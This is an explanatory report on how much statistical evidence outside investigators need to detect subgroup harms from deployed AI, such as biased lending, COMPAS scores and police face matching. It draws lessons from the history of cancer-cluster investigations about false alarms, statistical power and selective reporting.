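# How much evidence outside investigators need to detect subgroup harms from deployed AI

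## What is a subgroup harm, and what counts as evidence of one?

A subgroup harm is a worse outcome, or a higher error rate, that a system produces for one group of people than for others. With AI, such harms usually arise when a model makes or influences decisions about many people, such as whether to grant a loan, interview a job applicant, check a benefit recipient for fraud, or treat a face in a CCTV still as a match for one in a police database. A model can be accurate on average and still make far more errors for some groups. This pattern isn't visible in a single decision, so investigators have to compare groups. A measured gap between groups in a rate, such as the rate of approvals or false matches, is called a disparity.

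All four kinds of decision have drawn scrutiny. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) collected 15 US enforcement actions in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*. They include a New York State inquiry into whether the Apple Card's credit algorithms disadvantaged women, and a federal case against iTutor, whose recruiting software allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. In the Netherlands, the student-finance agency DUO used an algorithm to choose which grant recipients to check for misuse. DUO gave its data to outside auditors, who found a discriminatory impact (*Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025). British police and other agencies run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, and the matching algorithm has been independently tested (Home Office, *Summary*, 2025).

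An outside investigator is anyone, such as an academic auditor, a journalist or an employee acting alone, who tests a deployed AI system without the operator's full data and authority. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy note in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) that external researchers typically have only "black-box" access, meaning they can submit inputs and see outputs, while a company's own teams can inspect the model and its training data. Even a regulator can be an outsider. Home Office tests in 2022 found that the police face matcher produced more false positives for women than for men, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Yet the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard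 of the algorithm's bias only the week before.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose a lender's model approves 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. Suppose also, for now, that someone knows which applicants would have repaid.

| | A: would repay | A: would default | B: would repay | B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40 | 10 | 32 | 8 |
| Refused | 10 | 40 | 8 | 52 |

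Each group has its own confusion matrix, a two-by-two table that compares decisions with the truth. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) derives the common fairness measures from these tables.

The approval-rate gap is 50% minus 40%, or 10 percentage points, and the ratio of approval rates is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. Neither figure depends on who would have repaid, but the false-negative rate does. It is the share of people denied among those who should have been approved, which is 10 of 50 in group A and 8 of 40 in group B. Both rates are 20%, so the false-negative gap is zero. The false-positive rate is the share of people approved among those who should have been denied. It is 10 of 50 in group A (20%) and 8 of 60 in group B (13%), a gap of about 7 percentage points.

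Whether false negatives or false positives cause the harm depends on what a "positive" is. For a loan, a positive is an approval, so a false negative hurts the applicant. For a fraud flag or a police face match, a positive is closer to an accusation, so a false positive harms the person flagged or matched. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a screening test that leads to a second look, where equal false-negative rates may matter most, and a decision to detain someone, where equal false-positive rates may matter most.

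The same gap can also look small as a difference and large as a ratio. The National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, tested the police face matcher and found false-positive identification rates of 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, according to the technology news site DIGIT. This rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a candidate. The rates for white and Asian subjects differ by only about 4 percentage points, a smaller gap than the lender's, but the rate for Asian subjects is 100 times as high.

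US employment guidelines use a ratio. Under their four-fifths rule, a difference counts as substantial if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. The lender's ratio is exactly 0.8, so it passes, but it would fail with 39 approvals in group B. Chien and colleagues point out that the agency behind the rule calls it "merely a rule of thumb". Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects more generally to comparing one computed number with a fixed cut-off, because in small groups that number varies a lot by chance.

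The lender's model therefore looks fair on wrongful refusals, narrowly passes the four-fifths rule and fails a requirement of equal approval rates. Adjusting the model doesn't remove the conflict. If the lender approved ten more people from group B to close the approval gap, group B's false-negative rate would drop below group A's unless all ten would default.

The best-known real dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk score was about equally reliable for both races: similar shares of the Black and white defendants with such a score went on to reoffend. The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate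 impact*, reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides were right. She then showed why, with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

Here *FPR* and *FNR* are the false-positive and false-negative rates, *p* is the share of the group that is actually in the positive class, and *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of positive calls that are correct. The lender's table fits this formula. In each group, 80% of approved applicants repay and the false-negative rate is 20%. But *p* is 50% in group A and 40% in group B, so the false-positive rates must be 20% and 13%.

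In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants reoffended within two years, against 39% of white defendants. If the other terms in the identity are equal, those figures make the Black false-positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. COMPAS also had a lower false-negative rate for Black defendants, which widened the gap. Moving the high-risk cut-off from 4 to 7 on the ten-point scale, as some critics proposed, left a significant imbalance. An investigator who reports a disparity therefore has to name the measure, because the operator can often truthfully cite another on which the system passes.

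Outside investigators seldom have much choice of evidence. A lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, and an employer never learns how rejected candidates would have performed. Investigators can compare approval rates across groups without that information, which is one reason so many outside findings rely on them.

### Fifty approvals against forty

Without the repayment columns, the investigator knows only that the system approved 50 out of 100 people in one group and 40 out of 100 in the other. Even a system that gave both groups the same chance of approval would rarely approve exactly the same number from each, so the investigator needs to know how likely a ten-point gap would be if the chances were equal.

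The standard calculation starts by assuming that they were. Pooling the groups gives 90 approvals in 200, a common rate of 45%. With 100 people in each group, the gap between two samples drawn at that rate has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of

$$\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{100}\right)} \approx 0.070$$

or 7 points. The observed gap is 10 points, about 1.42 standard errors from zero. On a normal curve, a deviation at least that large, in either direction, comes up about 16% of the time. That is the p-value: 0.16. In words, if both groups had the same chance of approval, roughly one pair of samples in six would still show a gap of ten points or more, one way or the other.

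A p-value of 0.16 does not mean there is a 16% chance that the lender's system is fair. The calculation assumes equal treatment, so it cannot measure how probable equal treatment is. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this first among 25 common misreadings. It adds that a p-value tests every assumption behind it, including that the sample was random and that nobody picked this comparison because its p-value was small. If a journalist is working from records that readers sent in, a tiny p-value might reflect unequal treatment or simply which readers chose to write in.

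The 95% confidence interval is more useful because it shows which true gaps fit these data reasonably well. The usual formula takes the observed gap and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, again about 7 points each, which gives a range of about −4 to +24 points. The true gap could therefore plausibly be anything from a slight advantage for group B to an approval rate 24 points higher for group A, which would be a serious disparity. The single best estimate is still 10 points. The 95% describes the method. If many investigators drew valid samples and computed intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. It does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

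### False alarms and misses

An investigator can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or type I error, is concluding that a disparity exists when there is none. A miss, or type II error, is failing to detect a disparity that does exist. The significance level is the false-alarm rate, when there is no disparity, that the investigator agrees to tolerate before seeing the data. By convention it is 5%, and a result with a p-value below 0.05 is called "statistically significant". Power is the chance that the test will detect a disparity of a given size if it exists. Planners usually aim for 80%, and the number of decisions they need to reach it depends on the size of the disparity and on the measure.

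Both rates describe how a procedure performs over many uses. They do not give the chance that a particular finding is wrong, so a 5% significance level does not mean that 95% of the disparities investigators announce are real.

The lender's p-value of 0.16 is above 0.05, so the gap is not statistically significant. The audit found a ten-point disparity but could not rule out chance, so a company would be wrong to announce that the audit found no disparity. Even if the true gap is ten points, an investigator with two samples of 100 would get a significant result only about 29% of the time.

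Mistaking a non-significant result for evidence of no effect is common even among people with statistical training. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In research on Australian university students, 39% read a non-significant result as showing "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw confidence intervals. An interval from −4 to +24 makes it hard to claim there is no effect. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling a subgroup "unresolved" when the sample isn't enough to certify its gap. "Unresolved" also describes the lender better than "fair" does. Unresolved results can be significant when combined. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies, each with a p-value of 0.10,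 whose combined p-value is 0.01.

A small change in the data can also move a result across the 5% threshold. Had the lender approved 36 people from group B instead of 40, the p-value would have fallen to about 0.046, and the investigator could have reported a significant disparity. In 2016, the American Statistical Association warned against basing policy decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold (Retraction Watch, *We're using a common statistical test all wrong*, 2016). In large samples, even very small differences can be statistically significant. With a million applicants in each group, approval rates of 45.0% and 44.8% would give a p-value of about 0.004, though a gap of 0.2 percentage points might not matter to anyone.

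### Gap, cause and justification

Significance tests address only whether there is a gap. Whether the system caused the gap and whether the gap is unjustified are separate questions, which investigators, reporters and operators often confuse with each other.

A real gap in approvals can arise from differences that exist before the model is applied, such as a difference in income between the two groups of applicants. In the Apple Card inquiry, as Chien and colleagues recount, the bank could point to factors such as credit score, debt and missed payments behind each decision that a customer had complained about. State investigators used regression to compare applicants who were alike on such factors, and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Adjusting for relevant factors can also reveal a disparity that a raw comparison hides. Ferrara describes models that look even-handed on average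 but consistently rank members of one group lower than other people with identical relevant qualifications.

The people who use an AI system can also affect whether it harms a subgroup. When the National Physical Laboratory ran searches through the police face matcher, differences in false matches came from the algorithm. Whether a false match becomes a wrongful arrest depends on the officers who receive it. The Home Office says that trained staff check every candidate and that officers must seek corroboration. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know this, according to a Guardian story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Both the software and the officers would contribute to a disparity in arrests, and tests of the software alone could not show how much each contributed.

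US discrimination law treats justification separately from the other two questions. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) explains that a claimant first needs statistical evidence of a gap and a causal link, and the defences are considered only after that. The lender in the example could point out that fewer people in group B would have repaid. No test can settle whether that defence is good enough, because fairness is, as Chouldechova puts it, "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The strength of the defence depends heavily on what the predictor measures. Tenants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, a company whose algorithm scores rental applicants, partly over its use of credit history. They argued that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to have poor credit scores for historical reasons, and that the scores were a bad guide to people with housing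 vouchers, because the voucher guarantees the landlord a monthly payment. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it screens voucher holders.

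## Why did most suspected cancer clusters dissolve?

People who suspect a cancer cluster are in much the same position as someone testing an AI system from outside. They know of some people who were harmed and have a cause in mind, but they usually lack the denominator, the total number of people in the group who faced the same risk. Health agencies can often supply it, and they have investigated suspected clusters since at least the 1960s. Their files are the best-documented record of how often a worrying pattern holds up once everyone at risk is counted.

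The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) defines a cancer cluster as a greater than expected number of cases of the same cancer, or of cancers with related causes, in a defined group, place and period (*Cancer Characteristics, Definitions, and Recent Investigations*). The usual measure is the standardized incidence ratio, the number of observed cases divided by the number expected from a reference population such as the state. In 2023 a US Air Force Reserve unit on a closed, contaminated base listed 18 colleagues who had developed cancer over ten years. Military epidemiologists applied the state's cancer rates to the unit and expected about 50 cases, which gives a ratio of about 0.36 (Britt, Beam and colleagues, 2026, *A Standardized Approach to Non-Infectious Disease Cluster Investigations*). Even if the list had missed half the cases, the unit would have had less cancer than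 expected.

### What the investigations found

The most complete tally comes from Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012), in *Cancer clusters in the USA*. They looked for every public report of a state or federal investigation between January 1990 and September 2011. They searched the web, the medical literature and federal databases, and contacted the health departments of all 50 states and the District of Columbia. They included investigations that began because a community thought it had too much cancer, and excluded workplace clusters, and studies that began with a known chemical hazard and no prior worry about cancer rates. They found 428 investigations in 38 states, about 60% of them from Illinois and Texas.

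Some investigations covered several kinds of cancer, so the reviewers counted 567 cancers of concern. They called a concern "confirmed" if the report showed a statistically significant rise in the same cancer and the same group of people that residents had first named. A rise in only one cancer among one age group didn't count if residents had worried about all cancers. The reviewers used a looser rule for Texas, because residents there mostly worried about all cancers while the agency analysed them one at a time. There, they accepted a recommendation of further investigation or observation as confirmation, even if rates weren't clearly raised.

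Investigators confirmed 72 of the 567 suspected increases, or 13%, and 15 of the 72 came from Texas. Three investigations reported some link to a suspected exposure, and only one found a clear cause. Some of the 72 may be false alarms, since a 5% false-alarm rate could have produced up to 28 even if no community had faced a raised risk. But an unconfirmed increase doesn't prove that the risk was normal, because most of these populations were too small for a test to reliably detect an increase.

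Official pages often get the total wrong. The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Clusters* cites "576 cancer cluster investigations", and Britt and colleagues repeated that number in 2026. Both transposed the digits and mistook cancers of concern for investigations. Goodman and colleagues also mistook cancers of concern for investigations in their own discussion.

Other tallies look much the same. They include the CDC's summary of its own early work and Minnesota's figures, which appear in the CDC's *Guidelines for Investigating Clusters of Health Events* (1990). *Investigation of Occupational Cancer Clusters* (Schulte, Ehrenberg and Singal, 1987) and *Health Hazard Evaluations of occupational cancer cluster concerns* (Shi, Rinsky and colleagues, 2023) also tally requests to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which investigates hazards in American workplaces.

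| Investigations | Number | Excess or cluster found | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, 1961–1982 | 108 | – | none clear |
| Minnesota, reported by 1990 | over 500, six of them full-scale | – | one important finding, in a workplace |
| US workplaces, 1978–1984 | 61 | 16 | five plausible |
| US communities, 1990–2011 | 428 | 72 of 567 cancers | one clear |
| US workplaces, 2001–2020 | 174, of which 158 reached a verdict | 7 | none identified |

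In the older workplace review, statistical significance was a poor guide to cause. Of the 16 excesses, eight were statistically significant and five had a plausible workplace cause. None had both, although investigators left the question of cause open for one shoe factory. Some verdicts in the later review rest on limited evidence, because investigators calculated cancer rates in only 14 of the 174 cases and otherwise relied on records, interviews and judgement.

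### Chance and the choice of boundary

Chance produces many clusters because there are many places where one could appear. Suppose the expected number of childhood leukaemia cases over some period is one in each of 1,000 towns. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, each town has a 1.9% chance of four or more cases. About 19 towns would therefore have at least four times the expected rate with no local cause. Residents of those towns can't tell from their own figures that the excess is due to chance.

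Looking at many diseases makes this worse. Raymond Neutra, then California's chief environmental health investigator, estimated that with 80 kinds of cancer in a registry, 2,750 of the state's 5,000 census tracts would have a significant but random excess of at least one, as Gawande (1999), in *The Cancer-Cluster Myth*, reports. That is about what a 1% false-alarm rate would give if the cancers varied independently:

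$$1-0.99^{80}\approx 0.55$$

At the usual 5% significance level, about 98% of tracts would qualify as having a cancer cluster. Goodman and colleagues report that a county-by-county analysis of 85 cancers in Minnesota found 100,000 "clusters", of which 10,000 had at least twice the statewide rate and 1,500 were statistically significant.

People find it hard to see patterns like these as random. During the German bombing of South London, some areas took several hits and others none, and people came to believe that the untouched areas housed German spies. The statistician William Feller later showed that the hits fitted a random pattern.

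Chance is more likely to produce an apparent cluster when someone draws the boundary after seeing the cases. Epidemiologists call this the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after a marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000 over a decade. A town of 20,000 people with two cases has exactly the expected number, so its standardized incidence ratio is 1. If both patients happen to live on one block of 100 people, where the expected number is 0.01, the ratio for that block is 200.

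In McFarland, a California farming town of 6,400 people, a woman whose child had cancer learned of four other children with cancer within a few blocks. Doctors then found six more in the town, which put its childhood cancer rate at four times the expected figure. But investigators studied the town because of those first cases, so counting them as evidence of an excess partly assumes the conclusion. Schulte and colleagues found the same problem in their workplace investigations. Investigators usually studied the most convenient group that included all the known cases, such as everyone in a building, and began the study period at the first case. All of them kept the original cases in the count. Schulte and colleagues recommend testing a hypothesis on new cases rather than the ones that suggested it.

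A badly drawn boundary can create an apparent cluster by leaving out exposed people who are healthy, or hide a cluster by leaving out exposed people who are ill. *Cancer Cluster Investigations* (Goodman, LaKind and colleagues, 2014) points out that residents tend to draw the boundary around people they know, while pollution follows a water main or the wind. An investigator who hears from five rejected loan applicants in one postcode may be tempted in the same way to define the harmed group by that postcode.

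### Mixed diseases, ageing towns and selective reports

Cancer is many diseases with different causes, so a count that combines them can look alarming without pointing to a shared cause. The eleven children in McFarland had nine kinds of cancer between them. In Los Alamos, New Mexico, residents found seven brain cancers in one small area, but some had started in other organs and spread to the brain. Such mixing was common. Of the concerns that Goodman and colleagues reviewed, 281 were about "all cancers", and 71% of the workplace requests that Shi and colleagues studied involved more than one type. Combining cancers can also hide a real effect, because a rise in one rare cancer barely changes a total made up mostly of common ones.

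A population's make-up can also produce a false cluster. According to the CDC guidance, one in two American men and one in three women will develop cancer in their lifetime. Risk rises with age, and patients now survive longer, so many residents of an ageing town will have had cancer even if local risks are ordinary. Comparing such a town with a younger population gives a false excess unless the investigator adjusts for age. Other characteristics can matter as much. Goodman and colleagues recount that when Klassen, Kulldorff and Curriero mapped prostate cancer in Maryland, they first found four significant clusters of high or low rates. The pattern changed after they adjusted for age, race and year of diagnosis, and again after they adjusted for neighbourhood and county measures of social and economic status.

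People also move, and the local count misses former residents who fell ill elsewhere. Workplace cancers mostly appear 10 to 20 years after exposure begins, so someone who develops cancer three years after moving to a town probably didn't get it from the local water. Schulte and colleagues describe an apparent cluster among firefighters who had attended a fire at a chemical dump. Their cancers appeared between a few months and five years after the fire, except for one that appeared before it.

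The clusters that reach the public are not a representative sample of those that people look for. Wartenberg's *Using Disease-Cluster and Small-Area Analyses to Study Environmental Justice* reviewed cluster studies published from 1960 to 1990 and found, in preliminary results, that 71% of the reported results were statistically significant. He suggests that communities with unusually little cancer don't contact the health department, and that significant results may be easier to publish. He doubts that publication explains the whole imbalance, since nearly a third of the published results were negative.

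Wartenberg's 71% and the 13% that Goodman and colleagues found aren't strictly comparable, because Wartenberg also included other diseases, seasonal patterns and workplace studies. But only five of the 428 community investigations came from peer-reviewed journals, so someone who relied on journals alone would have missed nearly all the failures. Anyone judging AI systems from published audits likewise needs to know how many audits found nothing and were never published.

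### Rothman's case and the successes

In his keynote speech at a 1989 national conference on disease clusters in Atlanta, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that studying individual clusters does not advance the understanding of disease. Goodman and colleagues summarise his five reasons. Single clusters are too small to study usefully. Reports often define the disease vaguely or mix several diseases. Investigators choose the population after seeing the cases. They rarely have a well-defined exposure to test, and sometimes have none. Finally, publicity can make unbiased data hard or impossible to collect. For instance, a parent who has read about a contaminated well may be more likely to recall that the family drank from it.

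Rothman objected more to the design of the studies than to their budgets, and later evidence supports him on this. Goodman and colleagues found that states with the resources for deeper investigations were no more likely to reach definite conclusions.

Wartenberg replies that some small clusters have led to major discoveries, which larger studies then confirmed. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues reported eight cases of a vaginal cancer in women aged 15 to 22. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with them. Vaginal cancers mostly affect women over 50, and DES caused this one in about one in 750 exposed daughters, according to *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*. Eight cases were enough to raise the alarm because almost no young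 woman otherwise gets the disease. If DES had instead caused the same number of extra cases spread among the common cancers, it would have raised the daughters' one-in-three risk of developing some cancer by about 0.4% in relative terms, and probably nobody would have noticed.

Vinyl chloride is an even clearer example. The CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974) described four cases of a liver cancer between 1967 and 1973 at a plastics plant near Louisville, Kentucky. All four men worked in a section that employed about 270 people. The entire United States had no more than 15 to 25 such cancers a year. Even at 25 a year in a population of about 210 million, the expected number among 270 people over that period was roughly 0.0002, so the observed number was some 20,000 times higher. Staff turnover makes this a rough figure, but if ten times as many people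 had worked in the section, the excess would still have been 2,000-fold. Investigators soon learned of three more cases at the plant and single cases at two others, which gave them evidence independent of the original cluster.

The residential cancer cluster in the Turkish village of Karain overcame Rothman's objections. Gawande reports 25 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer usually associated with asbestos, among fewer than 800 villagers, more than 7,000 times the expected rate. Saracci, Simonato and colleagues reported in *The age-mortality curve of endemic pleural mesothelioma in Karain, Central Turkey* (1982) that men and women died of the disease at similar rates. They had also compared Karain with Karlik, a similar village nearby, and found far more adult deaths in Karain. The cause was erionite, a fibrous mineral in the local soil and rock. In 1999, Gawande called Karain the only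 neighbourhood cancer cluster that had led to the discovery of an unrecognised carcinogen.

Goodman and colleagues' review identified a clear cause for only one cluster, in Charleston, South Carolina. Investigators there found cancer of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, at four times the rate expected from statewide figures, and the excess had lasted more than 20 years. Twelve of the 19 patients had worked at the naval shipyard, where asbestos was the obvious suspect. The excess was modest compared with the others, but investigators could explain it because the disease was rare and doctors already knew that asbestos caused it. For the same reason, they learned nothing new about the causes of cancer from the cluster.

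All these clusters involved a rare disease and a specific exposure that most of the victims shared, and in the three that produced discoveries the relative risk was very large. The CDC's 1990 guidelines describe a similar profile. Neighbourhoods seldom fit it. Neutra calculated that raising a cancer rate even sevenfold would require exposure to a carcinogen at about 70% of the maximum tolerated dose for a full year, which can happen in chemotherapy or some jobs but very rarely at home.

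The successes therefore only partly rebut Rothman's argument. They show that a handful of cases can be decisive, but not that investigators can find a cause for the typical alarm, which involves a common disease, a modest excess and a suspected source such as a nearby landfill. Disparities in AI systems cover a similar range. The police face matcher's hundredfold difference in false matches between white and Asian subjects is closer to the vinyl chloride case, while the lender's gap in approvals, 50 against 40, is closer to the typical alarm.

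### Woburn and Toms River

Two famous clusters fall between these extremes. In each, investigators confirmed an excess of childhood cancer in a place with contaminated water. They later found an association with exposure, but it was too uncertain to establish whether exposure caused the excess.

Residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, reported too many cases of childhood leukaemia, and state investigators confirmed a clear increase in boys but not in girls. The investigators found no significant difference in medical history or exposure between the sick children and two matched groups of healthy ones. Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen (1986), in *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water*, then implicated the town's drinking water. Wartenberg described their results as still controversial, but noted that a later report supported the original excess and found a decline afterwards, after allowing for the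 delay between exposure and disease.

Costas, Knorr and Condon returned to the question in 2002. They compared exposure to water from two contaminated wells in four periods, from two years before conception to diagnosis. Exposure during pregnancy was associated with about eight times the odds of leukaemia, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 94.67, so the data were compatible with both no effect and a very large one. None of the odds ratios was significant. The trend towards more leukaemia with higher exposure was significant for pregnancy, but not for the other three periods.

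In Toms River, New Jersey, the state health department found significant excesses of leukaemia and brain cancers among girls under five, but not boys. The childhood cancer rate in the surrounding township was 30% higher than expected, according to Gawande. When investigators compared the children's exposure to polluted water and air, they got some significantly raised odds ratios, some significantly lowered ones and many near 1. They concluded that several exposures before birth were associated with leukaemia in girls.

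Goodman and colleagues treat both results cautiously, and the difference between the sexes is a good reason for caution. A chemical could raise leukaemia rates in boys in one town and in girls in another, but chance differences between small subgroups would look the same. Both studies found the strongest association with exposure before birth, and both towns had contaminated water before anyone counted the cases. These facts favour a real effect, but they don't make up for the small numbers. As of 2012, no study in another setting had confirmed either association.

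## How often do investigations miss a real cluster?

Nobody can count the clusters that investigators have missed, because an investigation produces the same paperwork for a town whose raised risk fell short of statistical significance as for a town with no raised risk. Under the CDC's 1990 guidelines, an agency that can't confirm an excess ends the investigation and tells the person who raised the concern. Some places produce no such paperwork. Goodman and colleagues found that Kansas, Nebraska, North Dakota and Vermont usually settle these inquiries by phone, by letter or at public meetings, and that Alaska's registry doesn't investigate clusters because its population is so sparse. Other clusters may never reach an agency. In *Guidelines for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns*, Foster, Lavery and colleagues report that only about half of the health agencies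 they surveyed routinely search their own data for places with high cancer rates.

Epidemiologists have to calculate the miss rate by assuming a true increase of some size and working out how often a test would fail to detect it in a population of a given size.

### A town with three expected cases

Wartenberg did this for American communities with an inactive hazardous-waste site on the federal priority list. Among those with at least 2,500 residents, the median population in 1990 was under 18,000. Childhood leukaemia strikes about one person in 30,000 a year, so over five years a town of 18,000 would expect

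$$\frac{18{,}000 \times 5}{30{,}000} = 3 \text{ cases}$$

He then generously assumed that investigators would find every case and have data on other risk factors for the whole population, and that exposure would multiply the risk by five, which is more than environmental studies typically find. Even then, the study would have less than a 50% chance of detecting a statistically significant effect.

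A simpler test, which only compares the number of cases with the expected three, shows why. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *k* cases when the expected number is *m*:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-m}m^k}{k!}$$

With *m* = 3, the chances of zero to five cases add up to 91.6%, which leaves 8.4% for six or more. That is too high for a test with a 5% significance level. The chance of seven or more is 3.35%, so the investigator needs seven cases to declare an excess. (The test is one-sided, because nobody asks for an investigation into too little cancer. Cases come in whole numbers, so no threshold gives exactly 5%.)

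Now suppose something has doubled the town's leukaemia rate. The expected number of cases is then six, one short of the threshold. The chance of seven or more is 39%, so the test misses 61% of such towns. If the rate has tripled, the test misses 21%.

| Cases needed | Chance if risk is normal | Chance if rate has doubled | Chance if rate has tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.4% | 55% | 88% |
| 7 | 3.35% | 39% | 79% |
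| 13 | 0.0016% | 0.9% | 12% |

Although a tripled rate is fairly easy to detect, Wartenberg's fivefold risk was not, because it applied only to exposed people. If a quarter of a town's residents drink from a contaminated well and face five times the usual risk, the rate for the whole town only doubles. Wartenberg also assumed that only 40% of residents were under 20. If the one-in-30,000 rate applies to them alone, the expected number of cases falls from 3 to 1.2. The threshold is then four cases, and even if half the children are exposed to a fivefold risk, the test detects the excess only 48% of the time.

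An investigator would have to wait about 17 years for this town to reach the roughly ten expected cases needed for at least an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate. The CDC's *Statistical and Epidemiologic Approaches* notes that the cases and the population are usually settled before the analysis begins, so a power calculation can only show whether there are enough of them. Schulte and colleagues rarely found a power calculation in the 61 workplace investigations they reviewed, and judged that power was typically very low. They also warned that investigators would tend to dismiss a newly introduced hazard as implausible, because too little time had passed for it to cause cancer.

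The arithmetic so far assumes a perfect count, but people often move away before a slow-developing cancer appears. Goodman and colleagues noted in 2014 that cancer registries usually lack patients' full residential histories. If newcomers at ordinary risk have replaced two-fifths of the people whose exposure doubled the town's rate, the expected number of cases falls from 6 to 4.8 and the chance of detection from 39% to 21%.

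### What simulations found

Investigators who know where or when individual cases occurred can use more elaborate methods than a simple count. Researchers measure the power of these methods by planting a cluster in thousands of artificial data sets and recording how often each method finds it. Wartenberg and Greenberg tested several methods this way in the early 1990s. Even when the planted cluster carried five times the normal risk, the methods needed at least 25 to 40 cases to reach 80% power. Wartenberg also cites a 1996 study in which power with 30 cases was generally below 50%. He concluded that cluster methods work best with at least 30 cases, and preferably 50. Most reported clusters are far smaller. Of the workplace requests that Schulte and colleagues reviewed, 45% alleged five cases or fewer.

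These minimums depend heavily on the cluster the researcher simulates. Two simulations used a fourfold risk to test the scan statistic, which slides a window along a timeline to find the stretch with the most cases. One needed 10 cases for 80% power, while the other, *Effect of relative risk and cluster configuration on the power*, needed about 50.

Newer methods do better, but small clusters with modest risks remain hard to find. In *Detection of clusters of a rare disease over a large territory*, most methods found small clusters with a 1.5-fold risk only 10% to 18% of the time, though one found them at least 60% of the time. When the risk tripled, every method had more than 80% power. Coarser geographic data can also make clusters harder to find. *Detecting cancer clusters in a regional population with local cluster tests* simulated a doubled risk. All three methods always detected clustering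 with data for each census tract, but with data for whole communities, two succeeded 73% to 86% of the time and the third only 19% to 42%.

These results come from easier conditions than a real investigation, because the researchers knew that a cluster was there and roughly what shape it had. Raymond Neutra, the California health official, said that in a real neighbourhood the risk would often have to be more than eight times normal for a cluster to be statistically significant. For example, if only a quarter of a case is expected, one case is not significant, and two cases are eight times the expected number.

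### One finding in nine

Low power also makes reported findings less trustworthy. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 towns, each with three expected cases, and ten of them have a doubled rate. The agency flags every town with seven or more cases. About 33 of the 990 ordinary towns (3.35%) reach that threshold by chance, and about four of the ten affected towns (39%) reach it too. Only about one in nine of the 37 flagged towns has a real problem. The agency also misses about six of the ten real clusters, which are among the 963 towns it has no reason to look at again.

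Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the general formula. Let *R* be the ratio of real effects to non-effects among everything tested, and α the false-alarm rate. Then

$$\text{share of findings that are real} = \frac{\text{power} \times R}{\text{power} \times R + \alpha}$$

This is the positive predictive value from the COMPAS dispute, applied to investigations instead of defendants. In the example *R* is 10/990, or about 0.0101, and the formula gives

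$$\frac{0.394 \times 0.0101}{0.394 \times 0.0101 + 0.0335} \approx 0.11$$

A finding is more likely to be real than false only if power times *R* is greater than α. With this test, about 80 of the 1,000 towns would need to have a doubled rate. Lower power also makes a positive result less likely to be real. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* considers 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, tested at the 5% level. With 80% power, 64% of the positive results are real, but with 30% power only 40% are.

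Ioannidis also allows for bias, meaning choices in design, analysis or reporting that turn a negative result into a finding. Redrawing the boundary around the known cases is an obvious way to do this in cluster work. If such choices turned one in ten of the negative results in the 1,000 towns into findings, there would be about 129 false alarms, and only one finding in 29 would be real.

To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 1,000 towns to 5% or less, an agency would have to require 13 cases instead of seven. It would then detect fewer than 1% of the towns with doubled rates.

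Investigators in Brisbane faced this problem when ten women at a broadcaster's studios developed breast cancer, against 1.6 expected. Coory, Wills and Barnett (2009) reanalysed the case in *Bayesian versus frequentist statistical inference for investigating a one-off cancer cluster*. Taken alone, the result has a p-value of 0.000014. The official panel reasoned that any of about 40,000 similar-sized groups of Australian women could have reported a cluster, and adjusting for that raises the p-value to 0.44. Management evacuated the building even though the panel found no likely cause there. The panel was worried, however, that the patients were relatively young and had worked at the site for a long time.

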